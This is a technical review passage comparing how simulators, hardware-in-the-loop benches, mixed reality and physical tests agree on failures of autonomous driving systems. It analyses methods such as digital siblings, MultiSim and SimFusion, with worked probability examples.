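Mandrioli and colleagues showed that results can change between kinds of test by putting the same ten faults into a drone's software and testing it at three levels. At the software level, the program ran on a simulated processor. At the hardware level, it ran on the drone's own computer with simulated sensor readings and motion. The third level was real flight. The team compared each faulty flight with a normal one.

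| Fault | Software test | Hardware test | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor command rounded to zero | Disturbed | Disturbed | Disturbed |
| Wrong starting position | Disturbed | Disturbed | Disturbed |
| Inconsistent rotation data | Disturbed | Disturbed | Disturbed |
| Bytes of a motion reading swapped | Disturbed | Normal | Disturbed |
| Two rotation axes swapped | Disturbed | Normal | Disturbed |
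| Position estimate runs on an imprecise timer | Disturbed | Normal | Normal |
| Different timer for the camera readings | Disturbed | Normal | Normal |
| Two definitions of the motor command | Disturbed | Disturbed | Normal |
| Wrong clock setting in the operating system | Normal | Normal | Disturbed |
| Values updated in the wrong order | Normal | Normal | Normal |

Compared with real flight, the software tests produced three false alarms and one missed failure, and the hardware tests produced one false alarm and three missed failures. Each type of test matched real flight for six of the ten faults, so adding real hardware did not improve the overall match.

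The differences came from how the team had built each test level. The hardware bench fed in motion readings at a point past the code with the two swapping faults, so that code never ran. The simulated processor did not model time correctly, so two harmless timer changes caused crashes. Both benches read the motor command from a variable in the program, whereas the flying drone read it from the motor hardware.

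A better test bench would have changed some of these results. Mandrioli and colleagues note that dedicated electronics could have sent the simulated readings through the skipped code. The real flights were also an imperfect reference, because 4 of 30 flights without added faults crashed for no apparent reason. The team did not repeat most of the flights with added faults, to avoid damaging the drone.

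Mandrioli and colleagues argue that testing levels should differ from each other as much as possible, because the differences help to locate a fault. They reject the usual order, in which each level is closer to reality than the last. In their example, a motor that has to turn to a set angle swings back and forth in much the same way whether the software contains a calculation error or the processor runs the software every 0.06 seconds instead of every 0.05. Running the software without the real processor separates the two causes, because the swinging continues only if the software is at fault. This is good advice for debugging, but a team that wants to predict what a car will do on the road still needs to know how well each level matches the road.

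### A small car at four test levels

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) made the most detailed comparison for driving systems in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used a small-scale car with a camera and a depth sensor that they treated as a lidar, and built a digital twin of the car and its tracks in the Donkey simulator.

They tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a DAVE-2 network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The team trained it on nearly 180,000 images, all real, from laps of the first test room. The modular system finds obstacles by grouping lidar points, then plans and follows a path around them.

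Each driving system ran scenarios with the same track and obstacle positions at up to four test levels: software, vehicle in the loop, mixed reality and fully physical. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car drove on the real track, but the driving system received only simulated sensor data. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car so the simulator could draw the scene from the car's position. In mixed reality, the simulator added virtual obstacles to the car's real camera and lidar data.

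Scenario N1 placed two obstacles on straight stretches where the car could see them early. N2 placed one on a bend and another just after it. A third scenario used a second room with a different floor, narrower lane lines and a busier background, none of which the network had seen in training. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

| Driving system and scenario | Software | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Physical |
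|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, N1 | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, N2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, second room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, N1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, N2 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The results in N2 strongly suggest that the simulated images caused the end-to-end system's failures. The system still failed every run when the real car replaced the simulated one, but it stopped failing when real images replaced the simulated ones. On a standard scale of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the simulated images scored 0.21 to 0.23 against the real ones, and the mixed-reality images scored 0.81 to 0.93. A network trained partly on simulated images might have coped better, so these false alarms result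 from the combination of this network and this simulator.

In the second room, the simulator was too lenient instead. The same network passed every software run and failed every physical one. The researchers suggest the simulator's unchanging images hid how unfamiliar the real room was. A tester therefore couldn't correct for this simulator by assuming it is always too strict or always too lenient, even for a single driving system.

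For the modular system in N2, the software tests reproduced none of the four failures seen in the physical tests, while the mixed-reality tests also produced four. Both sets consisted of two collisions and two departures from the road. The collisions happened at the same place, and the departures differed slightly. The vehicle-in-the-loop tests produced two failures, but the car hit a different obstacle and left the road at a different place. Because this count was closer to the physical result than the software count was, comparing failure rates alone would make vehicle-in-the-loop testing look more realistic than it was.

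### Separating perception from motion

To find out why the modular system failed in N2, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed its perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. They repeated the scenario eight times in software and eight times with the real car, and the system passed every run. The difference between the simulated and physical paths also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. They conclude that perception caused the failures, because the lidar processing detected the obstacles too late. This problem did not appear in the software tests because the simulated lidar data was too clean. The researchers could not run the same test on the end-to-end system, which has no separate perception stage.

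The simulated car also moved quite differently from the real one. When both received the same throttle commands for three seconds, the real car travelled 2.87 metres and the simulated car travelled 0.87 metres (30%) further. However, the paper also reports a lower average speed for the simulated car, which is inconsistent with it travelling further in the same time, so the throttle results should be treated with some caution.

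In left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres, while its digital twin's was 0.98 metres, or 45% too small. In right turns, the real car's radius was 1.14 metres and the twin's was again 0.98 metres. The real car turned more tightly to the right, and the twin did not reproduce this difference. The researchers suspect that the twin was calibrated using right turns.

Nearly all these errors disappeared with the vehicle in the loop, as one would expect when the real car does the driving and the simulator only copies its position.

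Once the planner had the obstacles' positions, these large errors in motion had little effect because it also had the car's position and could adjust the steering to correct for a wrong turning radius. It could not compensate for an obstacle it had not yet detected.

Differences in motion may still have contributed to the failures. A car that detects an obstacle late has to swerve sharply, and the real car could not turn left nearly as tightly as the simulated one. When the real car was given the true obstacle positions, it had more time, so its wide turning circle mattered less. The experiment shows that the failures depended on imperfect perception, but not that perception was the only cause. Repeating the software test with the correct turning radius would help to establish whether motion also played a part.

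In small-scale experiments, simulated and real cars often carry out commands differently. In *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026), the simulated car followed the commanded speed almost ideally, while the real one ran on throttle settings with no correction for its actual speed. The real car's speed varied with the path planner, and the researchers did not isolate the reason.

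### How far the small-car results reach

The number of runs is small. For the end-to-end system in N2, 5 failures out of 5 runs against 0 out of 5 is unlikely to be chance (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.008). For the modular system, 4 out of 8 against 0 out of 8 gives p = 0.08, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test with true obstacle positions has the same counts and p-value. In the second room, 3 out of 3 against 0 out of 3 gives p = 0.10. The 2 failures out of 8 with the vehicle in the loop are compatible with both the software result and the physical one.

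Equal failure counts are weak evidence of equal failure rates, too. With 4 failures in 8 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 16% to 84%. The match between mixed reality and the physical test is more convincing because the collisions also happened in the same place.

The team did at least five physical runs and continued until at least four had succeeded, so the eighth and last run of the modular system in N2 must have succeeded. Fisher's test assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance, so its p-value of 0.08 is only approximate.

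The study also left out several of the differences described above. The driving systems ran on the same workstation at every level, so the study didn't test the effects of a slow control unit or of converting a network for a car's chip. In the physical tests, motion-capture cameras gave the modular system the car's position to within a millimetre. A real car has to estimate its own position, and errors in that estimate could cause further failures.

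Mixed reality was also flawed, because the virtual obstacles didn't always appear exactly where real ones would. The overlap between the two positions in the image was 90% for a single obstacle 1.2 metres away, but only 29% for two obstacles at 1.6 metres. Mixed-reality tests might therefore do worse in scenarios with more obstacles or at longer distances.

The researchers also list the size of the car, the simple tracks and the unrealistic graphics as limitations that may have exaggerated the differences. They expect full-size cars and industrial simulators to show similar problems, though not necessarily to the same extent.

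### Full-size vehicles

No published study seems to have run the same driving function at the model, software and hardware levels with full-size vehicle equipment and compared the verdicts. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those measurements do not establish which difference changed a verdict.

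*Validation of X-in-the-Loop Approaches for Virtual Homologation of Automated Driving Functions*, by Riedmaier, Nesensohn and colleagues, compares track, test-bed and simulated runs of a function that keeps a set speed or follows the car ahead. A real Kia Soul first drove four scenarios behind another car on a test track. The team then replayed the other car's recorded motion to the same Kia on rollers in a test bed, and finally to a purely simulated Kia.

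The table shows the published differences in speed and in distance to the car ahead for one scenario, as standard deviations. It gives both the average over the run and the largest value at any moment.

| Quantity | Test bed and track | Model and track | Five repeats on the test bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, average | 0.07 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Speed, largest | 0.42 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
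| Distance, average | 0.24 m | 0.59 m | 0.50 m |
| Distance, largest | 0.81 m | 1.46 m | 1.08 m |

The standard deviation of two values is their difference divided by √2, so the distance in the model differed from the distance on the track by up to about 2.1 metres. The real car on the test bed's rollers came closer to the track result, with a largest difference of about 1.1 metres.

However, repeated runs on the test bed differed from each other in distance more than the test bed run differed from the track. The automatic gearbox changed gear at different moments, which affected how the car accelerated. The model differed from the track by only slightly more than the test bed runs differed from each other.

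Riedmaier and colleagues also report that the track speed had a correlation of 0.9994 with the test bed's speed and 0.9974 with the model's. These figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because the Kia followed a car with the same speed profile in every run. Even a mediocre model would speed up and slow down at about the right times.

The model differed from the real car partly because it left out delays and the exact pedal response. The researchers also attribute part of the difference to a robot that pressed the real car's brake pedal. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) classifies the parts of a test bench as real, emulated or simulated, and counts a driving robot as emulated. A production car would brake without such a robot, so even the test-track reference was partly artificial.

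The experiment had no pass/fail rule, and the Kia's driving function ran on a prototype control unit. The experiment also left out the parts that caused the most trouble in the small-car study. The Kia received the other car's position by radio from precise satellite equipment, and the simulated versions used ideal sensors. The good agreement therefore applies to speed control with nearly perfect information. The experiment did not test how a full-size car that relies on its own cameras would compare across the same levels.

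## The case for trusting only failures that several simulators share

Physical tests like those with the small car and the Kia are too slow and costly to repeat for every failure that a search finds. A second simulator can rerun thousands of scenarios, so some researchers check whether simulators agree instead. They argue that if a driving system fails a scenario in several simulators built by different teams, the fault is probably in the driving system, because different programs are unlikely to have the same error on the same road. If it fails in only one, they argue, the fault is probably in that simulator. A failure that appears in every simulator tried is called simulator-agnostic.

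Borg and colleagues gave similar advice after the PeVi exchange, but they applied it only to finished tests. Two later methods make it part of the search for failures. Digital siblings combine the results of separate searches, and MultiSim runs every scenario in two simulators from the start.

### How digital siblings work

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) developed digital siblings for companies that can't afford a digital twin, which is a simulation of one specific vehicle. Such companies often use general-purpose simulators instead. The method combines the results of two or more of these simulators, the siblings, to predict what the twin would show. The study used BeamNG and Udacity for a lane-keeping task.

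1. The team trains the driving network on images from every simulator, so that it can drive in each of them.
2. It searches for failures in each simulator separately.
3. It migrates the tests, which means that every road found in one simulator also runs in the other.
4. For each simulator, it sorts all the roads into a grid called a feature map. Each cell holds roads with the same number of turns and a similar maximum curvature, and the cell's value is the share of its roads on which the car left its lane.
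5. It merges the two maps by multiplying the values of matching cells.

Suppose one cell holds ten roads, four from the BeamNG search and six from the Udacity search. After migration, both simulators have run all ten. If four of them fail in BeamNG and five in Udacity, the cell's values are 0.4 and 0.5, and the merged value is 0.2. If none fail in BeamNG, the merged value is zero, however many fail in Udacity.

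The merged map therefore shows which types of road cause trouble in both simulators, but not whether any one road failed in both. In the example, the four failures in BeamNG and the five in Udacity could have happened on nine different roads, and the merged value would still be 0.2. To find roads that failed in both simulators, a tester has to compare the results road by road.

### How well the pair predicted the twin

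The twin in this study was the simulator that comes with Donkey Car, not a model of a road vehicle. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes Donkey Car as an open-source kit for building one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled cars, with software for training them to drive. Biagiola and colleagues accepted the simulator as a reference because an earlier study had found no statistically significant difference between three networks' steering angles in it and in the physical car.

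The small-car experiments in the previous section give reason for caution about that choice, since a twin built in the same simulator turned differently from the real car and some of its verdicts were different.

The study covered three lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, each in two versions, one driving on ordinary simulator images and the other on images that another network had translated to look like photographs of a real track. The searches produced 10,260 roads in total, and the team ran the roads from the merged maps in the twin.

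To score the predictions, the team counted a cell as failing if at least one of its roads failed in the twin. It lowered the threshold for predicting a failure step by step, each time measuring precision (the share of predicted failing cells that did fail) and recall (the share of failing cells that it had predicted). The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect predictor. Random guessing would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2 here, because few cells failed.

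| Network and images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, simulator images | 0.654 | 0.512 | **0.684** |
| Chauffeur, simulator images | **0.774** | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, simulator images | 0.599 | 0.604 | **0.622** |
| DAVE-2, translated images | **0.403** | 0.306 | 0.398 |
| Chauffeur, translated images | 0.481 | 0.300 | **0.496** |
| Epoch, translated images | 0.586 | 0.565 | **0.641** |
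| Average | 0.583 | 0.500 | **0.597** |

BeamNG and Udacity combined were the best predictor in four of the six cases. On average, the pair did much better than Udacity alone but only 0.014 better than BeamNG alone. The published significance tests cover each simulator's correlation with the twin, not the differences between predictors, so the 0.014 gap could be due to chance. A tester who already knew that BeamNG was the better simulator would have gained little by adding Udacity. But a tester would not know this without a twin to compare against, and Biagiola and colleagues present protection from the worse simulator as one of the method's main benefits.

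They also tried predicting the twin's failures from how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. They used the smaller of the two simulators' values in each cell, so a cell's value was high only if the car strayed far in both. The pair predicted failures at least as well as the better single simulator in five of six cases, but three of those were ties and one was a lead of 0.002.

In a separate test, the networks predicted steering angles for recorded images without driving. In four of six cases, combining the two simulators' errors gave a distribution closer to the twin's than either simulator's own. With DAVE-2 on translated images, the errors were too small in BeamNG and too large in Udacity, so the combined distribution fell in between. This supports using two simulators when they err in opposite directions. Counting only shared failures helps in a different situation, when the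 simulators raise false alarms on different roads.

### How MultiSim searches in two simulators at once

Separate searches can waste much of their time. A search in Udacity may spend hours refining roads that fail only there, and the tester finds this out only after migrating them. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco designed MultiSim to avoid this by running each new road in both simulators before the search decides what to do with it. Each road x receives four scores:

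F(x) = ( f₁(x), f₂(x), f_d(x), f_a(x) ).

The search maximizes the first two, which are the largest cross-track errors in the two simulators. It minimizes the third, f_d, which is the difference between those errors. It also maximizes the fourth, f_a, which is the distance from x to the most similar road in an archive, to avoid producing the same road repeatedly.

Suppose the car strays 2.9 metres in both simulators on one road, but 2.9 metres in one and 0.4 metres in the other on a second road. If the two roads are equally novel, the search ranks the first higher. Ranking roads by agreement alone would work poorly, because the difference is also zero on a road where the car strays only 0.1 metres in both simulators. At the end, MultiSim reports only the roads on which the car failed in both.

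The researchers tested the driving systems DAVE-2, TCP and ViT, which uses a transformer. Using every pair of the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, they compared MultiSim with digital siblings and with searches in a single simulator. To check the results, they picked up to three failures from each failing cell of the feature map and ran each one five times in every simulator that the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed all of these runs.

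On average, 70% of the failures found with MultiSim were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a single simulator. The paper's abstract gives the advantage over a single simulator as 66%, although 70 is only 49% more than 47.

The averages combine very different results from different pairs. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only 26% for TCP. BeamNG and Udacity gave the highest share for TCP, up to 80%, but only 55% for DAVE-2. A tester with a new driving system would therefore not know in advance which pair to choose.

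Stocco's summer-school lecture *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares the methods for the most successful pair of simulators, BeamNG and Donkey. MultiSim reached 99%, digital siblings 90%, BeamNG alone 62% and Donkey alone 46%. The difference between MultiSim and digital siblings was not statistically significant for DAVE-2, although MultiSim found significantly more valid failures.

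For DAVE-2, MultiSim's main advantage over single-simulator searches was that a larger share of the failures it reported were valid. The search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as MultiSim did with BeamNG and Donkey, along with many more that did not recur in other simulators. Single-simulator searches also found their first valid failure sooner, after 22% to 26% of their budget, compared with 35% to 56% for MultiSim. For TCP, MultiSim was faster, needing 31% to 41% of its budget, compared with 59% to 80% for single-simulator searches.

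### Predicting disagreement to save time

Running every road in both simulators takes a lot of computation, so the researchers added a classifier that uses a road's shape to predict whether the two simulators will disagree. MultiSim discards a road without running it if the predicted probability of disagreement is above 70%. The best type of classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It reached F1 scores of 83% for DAVE-2, 74% for ViT and 78% for TCP.

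The table shows its effect on searches with BeamNG and Donkey. The counts are averages per search.

| System | Valid share, without → with classifier | Valid failures, without → with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 99% → 93% | 23.0 → 25.3 |
| ViT | 98% → 98% | 15.5 → 15.8 |
| TCP | 26% → 44% | 4.1 → 8.3 |

The researchers report that the number of valid failures rose by about 38% on average. Nearly all of the increase comes from TCP, where the count doubled from a low base and varied widely between searches. For the other two systems, the rise was 10% and 2%. The classifier also needs training data. For DAVE-2, this was more than 1,100 roads from ten earlier searches, half of which were designed to find disagreements.

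A classifier like this makes the method's central assumption harder to check, because it skips many of the roads on which the car would fail in only one simulator. Testing those roads would at least leave a record that an engineer could look at later. They tend to lie near the boundary between passing and failing, so the real car might fail on some of them.

### What a "valid" failure is

No physical car drove any of the MultiSim roads, so "valid" means only that another simulator confirmed the failure. The result depends on how that confirmation works.

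Part of the advantage of pairs is arithmetic. Suppose a search in simulator A finds 100 failures, of which 60 also fail in B, and 48 fail in A, B and C and so count as valid. Then 48% of the failures from A alone are valid. If a tester first discards everything that passes in B, 60 failures remain, and 80% of them are valid. The number of valid failures is still 48, and the percentage rises only because the tester has used B to remove 40 invalid ones. In the experiment, a failure found with a single simulator had to recur in two more simulators to count as valid, while a failure found by MultiSim had to recur in only one.

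Even with this advantage, the BeamNG and Udacity pair did no better than BeamNG alone for DAVE-2 (55% against 62%, not a statistically significant difference). Donkey, the simulator used to check this pair, was also the twin in the digital siblings study. So for DAVE-2, nearly half of the failures that BeamNG and Udacity shared did not occur consistently in the simulator that the earlier study had treated as the truth.

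Each pair's failures were also checked in a different simulator. Those from BeamNG and Donkey were checked in Udacity, where the car steers less sharply than in the other two. A simulator in which the car runs wide on most tight bends will confirm most failures on tight bends, whatever their cause. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco suggest that this may explain why Udacity seemed more reliable for checking failures than as a member of a pair. The 99% may therefore be partly due to Udacity's weak steering as well as to the choice of BeamNG and Donkey. Weak steering can't fully explain the result, because Udacity confirmed only 26% of the same pair's failures for TCP.

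Requiring five failures in five runs excludes real failures that happen only some of the time. If the car fails on a road in 80% of runs, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵). A failure found in one simulator had to recur in all ten runs across two others, and at the same rate the chance of that is 11%. The researchers say that testers can lower the threshold, and they expect a 100% failure rate to become harder to reach as testers add simulators.

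### How much two failures prove

A hypothetical example shows how reliable a shared failure is if simulators err independently. In it, the real car would fail 100 of 1,000 scenarios. Each simulator detects 80% of those failures and raises a false alarm on 20% of the other 900 scenarios. These rates are invented because no study has measured them for a full-size car in several simulators.

One simulator then reports 80 real failures and 180 false alarms, so a reported failure has a 31% chance of being real (80 out of 260). If a second simulator errs independently of the first, the two will share 64 real failures and 36 false alarms, so a shared failure has a 64% chance of being real.

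Bayes' rule in odds form gives the same result. Before any test, the odds that a scenario is a real failure are 1 to 9. Each simulator that reports a failure multiplies the odds by its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If one simulator reports a failure, the odds become 4 to 9 (31%), and if two do, they become 16 to 9 (64%).

Requiring both simulators to fail brings this gain but cuts the share of real failures detected from 80% to 64%. Other rules balance the gain and the loss differently.

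| What counts as a failure | Real failures reported (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Chance that a reported failure is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails in one simulator, the only one used | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| It fails in at least one of two | 96 | 324 | 23% |
| It fails in both of two | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| It fails in at least two of three | 90 | 94 | 49% |
| It fails in all three | 51 | 7 | 88% |
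| It fails in both of two that share all their errors | 80 | 180 | 31% |

The best rule depends on how a team will use the results. A team that can run only 60 physical tests would do well to use them on shared failures, and Biagiola and colleagues justify their method partly by the limited budget for field tests. A team that needs to know what could go wrong would discard a third of the real failures it had found if it trusted only shared ones, since 96 appear in at least one of the two simulators and only 64 in both.

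The last row of the table shows the main objection to this approach. If the second simulator repeats every error of the first, the chance that a shared failure is real stays at 31%.

Partial overlap is more likely than either extreme. If the second simulator repeats 80% of the first one's real failures and 60% of its false alarms, the odds that a shared failure is real are multiplied by the ratio of those shares, which is only 1.33. The chance that it is real then rises from 31% to 37%.

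### Why simulators may share their errors

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter accepts the majority's output. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the method's benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to *Probably not*, a University of Washington course slide that summarises their experiments, programs that different people had written to the same specification often had similar errors, so the assumption probably doesn't hold. Extra versions may therefore add some reliability, but less than they would if failures were independent.

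Driving simulators share more than a specification. Udacity and Donkey, for example, share a game engine and a type of vehicle model. In the lane-keeping studies, all three simulators drew an asphalt road on a flat green plane, because the researchers had matched the scenes to make the comparison fair. Matching the scenes removes accidental differences, but it also means that all three simulators share anything unrealistic about the scene. A network that fails because real roads never look like that could fail in all three, and the failure would count as simulator-agnostic.

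Something close to this happened with the small car, whose end-to-end network failed one scenario in every run with simulated images and passed every run with real ones. A second simulator with similarly artificial images might well have reproduced those false alarms.

Simulators can also miss the same failures. If every simulator in a set produces lidar data that is too clean, as the small car's simulator did, a system that detects real obstacles too late will pass in all of them, and searching for shared failures won't reveal the problem.

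Choosing simulators that differ in physics and rendering should reduce the overlap. The evidence from MultiSim is mixed. For DAVE-2, BeamNG and Donkey did significantly better than Udacity and Donkey, which share an engine. But only 55% of the failures shared by BeamNG and Udacity were valid, even though those two also differ in engine and physics. The open challenges Stocco lists for this line of research include more representative simulators and tests that include real hardware.

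The researchers trained all the lane-keeping systems on images from all three simulators, which may have made the simulators look more alike than they would in industry. For a system trained on real roads, each simulator's images would differ from the training data in their own way, so the system would probably have more failures that occur in only one simulator. Filtering out those failures would then remove more false alarms, but the figures from these studies would not apply.

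Testers can measure whether two simulators err independently if they have enough physical tests. They would take scenarios that fail in simulator A but pass on the track, run them in simulator B, and count how many fail there too. If 20 out of 100 fail in B, the 95% confidence interval for B's failure rate on such scenarios is about 13% to 29%. That would be consistent with the 20% expected from independent errors in the worked example, and far below the 60% expected from partly overlapping errors.

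Measurement becomes impractical when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to take it as given. A team could therefore show that agreement between two simulators helps sort failures, and still have no grounds for multiplying two tiny failure rates in a safety calculation.

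### What to do with a failure that only one simulator shows

In the worked example, 320 scenarios fail in exactly one of the two simulators, and 32 of them (10%) are real failures. That is the same rate as before any test, because the pass in one simulator exactly cancels the evidence from the failure in the other. Shared failures are far more likely to be real, at 64%. But scenarios that fail in only one simulator are still about 15 times as likely to be real failures as those that pass in both, of which only 4 in 580 are real.

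The argument therefore doesn't justify calling one-sided failures artefacts, even when its assumption of independence holds. Engineers should investigate them after the shared failures but well before the passes. Finding a failure's cause can often raise or lower its priority. If the car ran wide because the simulator allows it less steering than the real car has, the failure is probably false. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco saw TCP cut corners in Donkey and Udacity but not in BeamNG. This looks more like the network's own behaviour, and requiring all three simulators to agree would have discarded it.

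The exact cancellation also depends on the two simulators being equally good. Suppose the second simulator still detects 80% of real failures but raises false alarms on only 5% of the other scenarios. A failure that appears only in the second simulator then has a 31% chance of being real, compared with 9% for one that appears only in the first. When simulators differ this much, a tester also needs to know which one reported the failure. SimFusion uses this reasoning to treat failures that appear in only one simulator in the opposite way. Sorokin and colleagues count a failure that appears only in their more detailed simulator as one that the simpler simulator missed.

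## The case for treating the most detailed simulator as the reference

Counting how many simulators agree makes sense if they are about equally good. But many teams deliberately pair a simple simulator, for speed, with a detailed one, for realism. On this view, testers should go by the detailed one when the two disagree. They should treat a failure that appears only in the detailed simulator as one the simple simulator missed, and a failure that appears only in the simple simulator as a false alarm.

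Engineers at Waymo wrote this ranking into a formula. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, describe a search that divides its budget among simulators of different cost. A cheap version might, for example, use traffic that doesn't react to the tested car. They model the score of scenario x in simulator l as

θ(x, l) = θ₀(x) + α_l(x),

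where θ₀ is the score in the most detailed simulator and α_l is the deviation of simulator l, which is zero for the detailed one. Any difference between two simulators is then, by definition, an error in the cheaper one.

### Why a pass in a simple simulator can mean little

A simulator can't reveal a failure caused by something it leaves out. CommonRoad, a two-dimensional simulator for testing motion planners, moves the car exactly along the planned path, even on a sharp bend where a real car might run wide. A pass therefore shows that the plan was safe, but not that a car could follow it.

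In the previous section's worked example, a failure reported by one simulator had a 31% chance of being real. Suppose that simulator is the detailed one, and a simple one reports a failure in only 10% of scenarios with a real failure and 2% of those without. A pass in the simple simulator multiplies the odds of a real failure by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, so the chance falls only to 29%. When the two simulators were equally good, a pass in the second brought the chance back down to 10%.

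This is a good reason to ignore the simple simulator's pass, but it doesn't show that the detailed simulator is right, because the failure has only a 29% chance of being real.

### How MultiDrive runs one scenario in two simulators

The comparison is fair only if both simulators run the same scenario. *MultiDrive* (Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that rebuilds CommonRoad scenarios in BeamNG and runs them in both simulators.

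1. The tool converts each lane from a polygon into a centre line and a width, which is how BeamNG describes roads, and places the vehicles at the same starting points.
2. At each time step, the planner calculates a path for every automated vehicle.
3. In CommonRoad, the vehicle moves to the next planned position. In BeamNG, a controller turns the path into steering and throttle commands, and the physics model calculates where the vehicle actually goes.
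4. The planner starts its next plan from the vehicle's actual position and speed.

The team tried this on 80 scenarios, 78 with one automated vehicle and two with several. The starting positions and headings matched exactly in all of them. The sideways difference between the two simulators was largest on sharp turns, where the planner's simplified model of how a car moves is least accurate.

The researchers also compared a touring car, an off-road vehicle and a small city car in BeamNG on one winding road. The city car deviated most, but the shape of the road mattered more than the choice of vehicle. The vehicles drove at only about 5 m/s, so the comparison is weak evidence about fast driving, where tyres and suspension have more influence.

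BeamNG took an average of 182 seconds per scenario, and CommonRoad took 14. BeamNG also couldn't start a scenario with a vehicle already moving, so every scenario had to begin from a standstill. In this kind of test, the planner receives vehicle positions directly from the simulator, so BeamNG's extra detail affects the result only through how the vehicles move, not through its realistic images.

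### How SimFusion chooses a simulator

SimFusion uses the simple simulator when it predicts that both will give the same verdict, and the detailed one otherwise. Sorokin and colleagues tested it with two driving systems that also run on real vehicles. Autoware Mini, a compact version of the open-source Autoware software, drives a Lexus at the University of Tartu. FrenetiX, a motion planner, drives a Volkswagen van at the Technical University of Munich.

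| Driving system | Scenarios | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini | A pedestrian crosses the road; a slower car cuts in | True positions of obstacles, kinematic bicycle model | CARLA, with simulated lidar and rigid-body physics |
| FrenetiX | A lane change on a motorway with traffic | CommonRoad | BeamNG, connected through MultiDrive |

The team ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and labelled each one "agree" or "disagree". It then trained classifiers to estimate the probability of agreement from the scenario's parameters alone. For the pedestrian scenario, these parameters are the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to move.

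During a search, SimFusion runs each new scenario in the simple simulator if the estimated probability that the two simulators will agree is above 0.8, and otherwise in the detailed one. It uses the scores from both to create the next scenarios. A failure found in the simple simulator counts only if it recurs in the detailed one. MultiSim instead uses its classifier to discard scenarios likely to cause disagreement, which SimFusion would run in the detailed simulator.

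### Agreement that consists almost entirely of passes

The agreement rates given earlier, 78.5% for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, include only about ten scenarios that failed in both simulators. In most of the disagreements, the scenario failed only in the detailed simulator. If the detailed simulator is right, the simple one mainly misses failures and rarely reports false ones.

These rates don't apply to ordinary driving, because the team deliberately chose its sample to balance passes and failures.

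High agreement is also easy to achieve when most scenarios pass. A program that output "pass" every time, without simulating anything, would agree with the detailed simulator on every scenario that passed there. The simple simulator agrees more often than this program only if the scenarios that fail in both simulators outnumber those that fail only in the simple one, and only about ten failed in both.

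Sorokin and colleagues argue that predicting agreement between simulators is easier than predicting how a driving system will behave, but the two tasks are nearly the same when the simulators share so few failures. The simulators mostly agree when the system passes a scenario in the detailed simulator and disagree when it fails there, so a classifier that predicts agreement is largely predicting that the system will pass in the detailed simulator.

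The best classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.87 for the pedestrian scenario, 0.86 for the cut-in and 0.75 for FrenetiX. If agreement is the class to detect, these scores are no better than those from always predicting agreement, which would be about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX. In a small audit during the searches, the score for the pedestrian scenario fell to 0.74.

### What the routing gained

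The team gave each method the same time and ran each search six times. The table shows how many failures the detailed simulator confirmed per search, on average, out of all the scenarios tried.

| Scenario | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17 of 663 | 76 of 360 | 247 of 410 |
| Cut-in | 0 of 613 | 129 of 320 | 177 of 305 |
| Motorway (FrenetiX) | 6 of 273 | 16 of 70 | 44 of 118 |

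Averaged over the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. The ratio was 3.2 for the pedestrian scenario, 1.4 for the cut-in and 2.7 for the motorway. SimFusion also found 1.6 times as many as a method that uses a statistical model to predict scores and skips the simulation when the prediction looks reliable.

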